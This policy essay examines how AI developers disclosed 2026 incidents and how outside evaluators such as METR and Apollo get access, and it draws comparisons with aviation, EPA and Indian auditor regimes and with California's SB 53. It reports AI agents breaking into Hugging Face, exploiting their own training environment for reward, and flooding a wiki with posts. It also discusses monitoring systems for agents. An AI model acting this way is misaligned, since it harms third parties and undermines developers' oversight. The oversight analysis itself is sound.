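Four days after the tests resumed, the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI also admitted to a training error. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* highlights the finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, so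 OpenAI had encouraged the behaviour it was trying to prevent.

These admissions are specific and hurt OpenAI, so there is little reason to doubt them. However, readers can't know whether the list of mistakes is complete. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Readers therefore depend on OpenAI's own account of May and June.

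Companies also sometimes report, without pressure, that they broke their own policies. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, which was easy to admit because nobody was harmed.

Several of the more serious admissions come with a reassurance that also makes them less damaging to the company. OpenAI stressed that it had never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the break-in. Anthropic stressed that the newest of its three models had stopped after identifying its target as real, although the company also warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. Both points may be true and relevant, but a company finds it easier to admit a fault in a model it has withdrawn or replaced than in one it is still selling, so published admissions probably understate the problems in current products.

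### What aviation gives pilots in return for reports

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed, who worked for a different airline.

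The Aviation Safety Reporting System has passed on such warnings since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can confidentially report mistakes and hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details, then publishes reports in a database and sends out alerts about urgent hazards.

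In return, pilots get limited immunity. The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for breaking a rule if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reports it within 10 days, and the FAA has found no other violation by them in the past five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record, and the immunity does not cover crimes or accidents.

This removes much of the legal risk that kept Firm B silent. A confidential channel like this can warn everyone about a hazard, but it reveals little about which companies are careful. NASA removes the details the public would need to compare airlines. It also warns that the number of reports on a problem can't be used to tell how common the problem is, because people choose whether to report.

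Such warnings could have helped AI developers in 2026. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and Google's happened in May, all during tests run by the same outside firm. If either company had noticed at the time and filed a confidential report, the firm's other customers could have checked their own tests. But immunity would not have helped with incidents that the companies hadn't noticed.

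Anonymity would also be harder to preserve among AI developers, because very few companies could have run hundreds of advanced agents in a hacking test, whereas thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake. The Hugging Face break-in damaged another company, so it was closer to an accident than to a near miss. The aviation model fits the earlier warnings better, such as the alert of 27 June, which other developers might have recognised from their own tests.

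An investigator would need more than a short confidential report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. Much of this material could expose victims or help attackers. Anthropic said it promised only one lightly redacted transcript at first in order to protect the affected organisations, but it offered METR access to all the transcripts.

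Confidential incident reports do little to help other developers if the recipient doesn't share them. In September, outside researchers found that AI agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission then confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when. OpenAI may have told the regulator promptly, but other developers learned nothing from the episode until the researchers published their findings. NASA would have circulated the lesson without the company's name.

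### Companies that reported their own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers companies a bargain similar to the one for individual pilots. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA can cancel most or all of the punitive part of a company's fine for violating environmental law at one of its plants. The company must find the violation before the agency or another outsider does, report it within 21 days of discovery, and correct it.

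In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short examined whether such confessions are meaningful or, as a cynic would expect, limited to trivial violations and meant to keep inspectors away. They found that regulators did shift their attention away from plants that had reported themselves. Those plants then improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance, so the lighter scrutiny seems to have been justified.

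The companies chose whether to report, so the study can't fully separate the effect of reporting from the effect of the kind of management that chooses to report. For example, a new plant manager who takes the law seriously might both report violations and improve the plant. This limitation matters less to an outsider, who mainly wants to know whether a company that reports is likely to be safer afterwards.

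Their earlier study of the same programme, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), limits how far the finding applies to AI. Plants were more likely to report their own violations if the authorities had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if the law gave them immunity for what they reported. Their candour depended on an agency that could inspect them, much as the nuclear industry's peer inspections depended on the backing of a regulator. The plants were also reporting breaches of written law, whereas an AI developer mostly decides for itself what counts as an incident, and can admit to several minor ones without mentioning a serious one.

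The EPA's conditions are still a useful standard for the 2026 disclosures. Anthropic would easily meet the deadline, because it notified the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents and published three days after that. OpenAI would miss it by at least eight days in the Medicare case, even if the email to the agency counted as a report. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would fail the conditions however fast it acted, because the victim found the break-in first. Google would have to show that it found and reported its incidents before the newspaper called. Such a rule gives companies a reason to search their own logs early, since an incident they find and report themselves brings a smaller penalty than one somebody else finds.

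## What outside evaluators may see, who pays them and what they may publish

Google disclosed its incidents only after a newspaper asked about them. An outside evaluator working inside the company could have asked months earlier, if the company had let the evaluator see the records and publish what they contained. Developers usually choose their own evaluators and negotiate the terms of access and publication with them. The best evidence on how much such terms matter comes from factories in western India.

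### Factories that no longer chose their auditors

The state of Gujarat requires many of its most polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could lose the client to a more obliging competitor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published in 2013, describe a two-year experiment that removed this pressure. They divided 473 factories at random between the old system and a new one, which made three changes:

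- The organisers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so their income no longer depended on pleasing the factory.
- Other technicians revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements, which is called a back-check.

In the second year, auditors could also earn more by being accurate.

Duflo and colleagues found that under the old system, auditors reported 7% of factories as over the limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust, when 59% actually were. The auditors had therefore passed at least 88% of the factories that were over the limit (52 of every 59).

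The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives and not from hiring more honest auditors.

The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the differences between factories, and most of the fall came from the worst polluters. Responsible Care's outside certification had no such effect, perhaps because its auditors checked management systems, whereas the auditors in Gujarat measured chimney emissions. The experiment can't show how much each change to the audits contributed, because the new system introduced them together.

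The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI, but the remedy is harder to copy. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get roughly the same number, but nobody has a comparable instrument for detecting whether a model has hidden aims. Random assignment needs many auditors who can do the same job, but only a few organisations can evaluate the most capable models. The experiment also had the backing of the state's pollution regulator, which approved the changes and took part in the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

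METR, which carried out most of the evaluations described below, avoids the most direct form of the Gujarat auditors' conflict of interest. It is funded by donations, and its *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. However, AI companies do give it access to their models and tokens (prepaid use of those models), which it also uses for its own research. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, describes a similar exchange, in which companies provided computing credits while METR piloted informal tests of their models.

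METR depends on the companies more for access than for money. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one factory as a client could look for another, but very few companies have models like Anthropic's or OpenAI's. A company that disliked a report could decline to invite METR back. Paying evaluators centrally would not remove this pressure, because the company would still decide who gets access.

### Four levels of confidence in an audit

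How much an audit can establish depends on what the auditor has to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit, with audits at higher levels relying less on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended starting point for all developers of advanced AI |
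| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risk across the company | The recommended near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues place current practice no higher than AAL-1 because most outside assessments use only public information and public products. When developers give evaluators more access, they usually do it through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

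The two highest levels need techniques and institutions that don't exist yet. Suppose a developer tells an auditor about four training runs but has carried out five. Interviews and documents might never reveal the fifth. To rule out a hidden run, the auditor would need something like an independent record of what all the company's chips did, in a form that didn't expose the company's methods. Brundage and colleagues want developers and auditors to start piloting such techniques now.

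The paper also proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work on standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Findings would expire when the facts behind them change. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all gain from more auditing. Evaluators had more say in the scale than developers did, though that doesn't make the proposals wrong.

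### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In each, METR judges whether Anthropic's argument about a risk is sound. For the 2025 pilot, METR received existing internal documents, some of them unredacted, and written answers to its questions. It also interviewed key employees.

In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's assessment, in its February report, of the risk from automated research. Anthropic had based the assessment partly on a survey of staff about how much its models helped them. METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected that the survey had too small a sample and badly framed questions, and that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it fully. These objections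 concerned Anthropic's evidence and reasoning, and did not show that the risk was high.

METR then wrote a second version of its review to allow for changes it expected Anthropic to make. That version, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), kept METR's objections to the survey and to the gap in the argument. The report and the review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither applied to Claude Mythos Preview.

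METR's November 2026 review shows why it matters that evaluators see more than the public does. METR read both the public version of Anthropic's August risk report and a private one. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which readers of that version alone could not have discovered. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, so readers don't know exactly how much the public version understated the acceleration.

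Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment by METR of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies, and the resulting report needed few redactions. At the top of that report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR said in one sentence, without revealing anything confidential, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

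### Three weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI set much tighter terms for a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on company devices that "never left the premises".

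The evaluators found gaps in the monitoring and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every problem affecting the safeguards it actually used, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had. Both groups had agreed to this and expected future evaluations to be more transparent. METR had run a similar three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring and published an account of it in March.

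While the pilot was under way, METR and Redwood were also investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI could again redact their report. In the LessWrong discussion of their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter objected that such a report was not independent, since OpenAI could remove what it disliked, refuse access in future or stop providing free tokens. This objection goes too far, because the investigation made public how large the attack had been. But the commenter was right that a company can influence a report without redacting anything if the evaluators want to be invited again.

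### METR's desk at Anthropic

On 12 September Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. The negotiations that followed were difficult. Reuters reported in mid-October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although someone familiar with the talks thought Anthropic had recently become more open.

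Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic told its staff they could share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The six could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

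Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may publicly describe those redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is alone in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which specialises in biosecurity, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. If SecureBio published nothing, outsiders could not tell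 whether it was still working, had found nothing of interest or had failed to get permission.

Anthropic says that evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company. It is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. A firm that charges clients for evaluations would have much the same reason to please them as the auditors in Gujarat had, so readers of Faculty's evaluations would need to know who paid for the work and who could end the contract.

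Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners or decide what they may look at, and the regulator behind them can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish. Bank examiners, like nuclear inspectors, keep most of their findings confidential, but this works because somebody with authority reads them.

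### An assessment without most of its evidence

METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This separate project began before the embedded team's arrangement and had its own terms. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published the result on 5 November.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what it saw. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys and documents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews covered a wide range of topics but excluded particularly sensitive ones, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. Two of its researchers also spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data and giving feedback. METR believed that these two knew more about the subject than anyone else at the company,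 which would make them the best guides available, but it was relying on the company it was assessing to explain the data. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, the depth of access resembles AAL-2, but METR's dependence on the company is closer to AAL-1.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration was due to AI. It wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One piece of evidence it could publish was an index of test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

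The full report was about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. METR also said that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

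METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, adds that METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR also included a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss.

The published part still revealed that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the report showed that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The assessment may have influenced the company's decision later that month to declare its research threshold met, but Anthropic had all the underlying data itself, so the timing doesn't prove that it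 did.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each organisation has its own task:

- Apollo assesses whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
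- Goodfire studies the inside of models during training to find and correct problems.
- METR looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and intends to assess the monitoring system again.
- Transluce looks for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their main training.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing, since OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but an evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it evaluates has an interest in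 staying on good terms with it.

Apollo has published its terms in the most detail. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those METR and Redwood had in the summer, when they could not independently disclose any redactions.

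The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring tool was switched off for two weeks, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes, but asking for confirmation could reveal who had talked.

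The table sets out how the terms differ. METR accepted no payment for its part in any of these.

| Arrangement | Access | Period | Redaction terms | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Internal documents, written answers and interviews in the pilot, and a private version of the August 2026 report | October 2025 to November 2026 | Anthropic's redactions limited the detail in November 2026 | Five reviews |
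| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose it | A broad summary of a 61-page report |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | Conclusions, without most of the key evidence |
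| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's risk assessment teams | Announced 15 October 2026 | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR may criticise publicly | METR can publish without approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and approved staff | Four months, announced 16 November 2026 | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports planned |

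### The September pledges

Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the November agreements fall short of this. Only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

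Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Von Arx's objection matters because an evaluator who has to request documents can ask only for those they have reason to think exist. An employee also learns things by accident, for example from a complaint in a group chat about a test that keeps failing. An evaluator limited to approved people and systems could easily have missed the scattered warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

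Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible organisations and valuable questions but has not met Altman's commitment. That seems right, judging by the published terms. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement the companies signed in late September. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

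Anthropic comes much closer to what Amodei promised. METR's team has desks, company computers and colleagues who are allowed to talk to it. But the ban on seeing model architecture is a real exception, because some questions about how a model behaves may depend on how Anthropic built it. Anthropic says it has the ban because evaluators may also work for its competitors, and that it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal review, when they really matter.

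Both companies still choose who evaluates them, and either could end its arrangement. Random assignment in Gujarat stopped companies from choosing their auditors. AI developers could give up some of this control by letting an independent body pick from the few qualified organisations, or by committing to an evaluator for several years with no right to dismiss it over an unwelcome finding.

### Three dismissals

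About six weeks before the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI said that an internal investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its 9 October statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said the decisions to fire them "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of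 Sensitive Information* had reported earlier that some of the information related to work with an outside organisation that analyses AI models.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired "because of the way I communicated with METR", but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang thought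 the message to remaining staff was "you could be next" if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute because OpenAI holds the evidence. If the company is right, it enforced a rule that any firm with valuable secrets would have. Even then, the dismissals could make evaluations worse. An employee who isn't sure which conversations with METR are allowed will probably say less, and evaluators learn much of what they know from people who volunteer it. Pilots know in advance which mistakes they can report without losing their licence. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing equally clear rules on what its staff may tell an evaluator, and by letting someone outside the company hear appeals.

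### How much secrecy the companies need

The companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions of 5 November. He said the details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was measuring. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

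Companies also worry that evaluators could pass secrets to competitors, deliberately or not. Anthropic has dealt with this by separating the embedded team from the rest of METR, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material. Outsiders might also steal information from an evaluator, which is an attractive target if it holds several developers' secrets. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

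The evaluators accept that some material has to stay private. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. The evaluators argue for publishing because the companies' decisions affect people who have no other way to learn about the risks. Governments and customers can't use a private report to decide whether to trust a company, though it may help the company fix its problems.

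McCandlish's argument is strong for training methods but weak for most other things. A competitor learns nothing useful from being told that a company redacted four passages, or that a conclusion depends on them. OpenAI's summer pilot withheld even that information, which is hard to justify on grounds of trade secrecy or safety. The argument also weakens once a company has fixed a flaw, because attackers can no longer use the flaw and publishing it may do the company little harm beyond embarrassment.

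Commercial sensitivity is harder to judge. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, when almost any fact about the speed of its research could move the price. A company in that position can sincerely think an important finding is too sensitive to publish. Apollo's contract rules out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. But a finding can be both unfavourable and confidential, and only OpenAI and Apollo will know which was the reason for redacting it. A referee who could read the redacted and unredacted versions, and had no stake in either, would be better placed to decide.

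### What a redacted conclusion can establish

Readers can infer much more from a redacted report if the evaluator may mention the redactions. Suppose an evaluator finds ten problems and the company removes six. If the evaluator may not mention the removals, readers see four problems and have no reason to suspect more. If it may disclose the number removed, readers know the list is incomplete. If it may also publish its overall conclusion, they know how serious it considers all ten. METR had roughly this last set of rights in November, so its heavily redacted report is more informative than a fuller one might be under the terms of the summer pilot.

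Readers who can't see the evidence for a conclusion still have to decide whether to trust the evaluator. METR is easier to trust because it took no payment and had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so the researchers weren't just confirming what they already believed.

Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish its main conclusion is only limited evidence of candour, because the conclusion did not clearly hurt the company. News that Anthropic's research had doubled in speed was alarming to people worried about safety but possibly attractive to investors. The finding that the August risk report had understated the acceleration is stronger evidence, because it exposed a fault in Anthropic's own disclosure.

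Outsiders can check part of METR's result. Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. When Anthropic releases those models, other researchers can test them and see whether the scores fit. They can't do the same for METR's conclusions about how much of the acceleration was due to AI and whether anything is likely to slow it down, because METR's reasons for them are largely redacted. METR itself was not confident in its conclusion about a slowdown.

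More people could check the evidence without it being made public. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audit reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary to the public. Mowshowitz would go further by having Congress subpoena the full report on Anthropic. Anthropic could also adapt Gujarat's back-check by letting a second team, which it had not chosen, read the same 100 pages and the data behind them. That team would publish only whether it agreed with METR and how confident it was. Competitors would learn almost nothing from this, and the public would no longer depend on a single organisation's judgement.

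## What the law adds when a published commitment is broken

An outside evaluator who finds that a developer has ignored its own safety framework can publish the finding if the contract allows it, but can't penalise the company. California has been able to penalise such companies since 1 January 2026, when Senate Bill 53 began requiring the largest developers to follow their own frameworks.

### A fine for breaking your own rules

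The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. The law doesn't set any threshold or prescribe any safeguard.

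By the time the company releases a new model, it must have published a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve this purpose. A developer could now be fined for publishing a card weeks after its model, as some did in 2025. But the law exempts models that a company shares mainly for evaluation, and a company might try to claim that exemption for an "experimental" release.

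The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether the company follows its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company redacts a required document, it must describe and justify the redaction, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years. In its summer pilot, OpenAI conceded less to METR and Redwood than these redaction rules require.

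Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of any covered company's yearly revenue and far less for the leading developers. MORSECORP, a much smaller business, paid $4.6 million to settle the case over its cybersecurity claims.

### The incentive to promise less

A company that writes its own rules can make them hard to break by wording them vaguely. Suppose Firm A promises not to release a model if expert attackers get past its filter in more than 3 of 200 attempts, while Firm B promises only "appropriate safeguards". Each then releases a model whose filter failed in 5 of 200 attempts. Firm A has broken its framework and could be fined under SB 53. Firm B probably hasn't broken its own, although its model is no safer. Before SB 53, Firm A risked only embarrassment, but the possibility of a fine now gives it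 a reason to adopt wording like Firm B's.

Other parts of the law have the opposite effect. Firm A can't remove the subject of safeguards from its framework, because the framework must cover all ten matters. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and this requirement addresses that problem. The ban on misleading statements should also make Firm B more careful about advertising its vague framework as a strict one.

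These pressures are fairly weak. Firm A could change its limit on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain itself four weeks later. It must give a reason, but it doesn't need the government to accept it.

A developer can also put the promises the law requires in a separate document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, defines loss of control in words very close to those of SB 53. This may be good drafting, since the company has to show that it covers what the law covers. But if the fine for breaking a framework applies only to the legal document, the stricter promises elsewhere become much harder to enforce, because the attorney general would have to rely on the ban on misleading statements, where the company can plead good faith.

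### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Five weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached this level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's main hacking tests.

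The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The table lists the risk from each dangerous ability alongside the safeguards. The safeguards for High cybersecurity include protections against a misaligned model "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. In the risk column, the danger that a model gets around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

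The watchdog group The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally. It argued that the High rating triggered the protections and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Failing to do so would violate SB 53.

In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it meant to require these safeguards only for a model with both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests, that internal experts agreed, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

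OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. Safeguards are meant to prevent the harm in the risk column, which requires both abilities. Under the framework, staff are also supposed to choose safeguards by working out how a harm could occur in the planned use.

The framework as a whole fits the Midas Project's reading better. A second table already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category. If the cybersecurity row required the same combination, it would add very little. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments a company can make in a safeguards report. So OpenAI could have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't autonomous enough to be dangerous, but it would have had to do so in a report and get its Safety Advisory Group's approval.

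At least one outsider had read the clause this way long before its meaning mattered. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the 2025 revision, describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment and doesn't mention autonomy as a condition. In February, Nathan Calvin of Encode also told his followers that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

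Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and its evidence was thin. OpenAI admits in the card that it had no robust tests for this ability and relied on substitutes. The card also reports mixed results from two outside organizations. The model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours. OpenAI had applied safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out a High hacking ability, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy.

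OpenAI also admitted in the card that it was monitoring the model's use inside the company only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. It probably would not have published this if it had quietly decided to ignore the clause. But it was late to still be explaining its promise on the day it released the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule beforehand.

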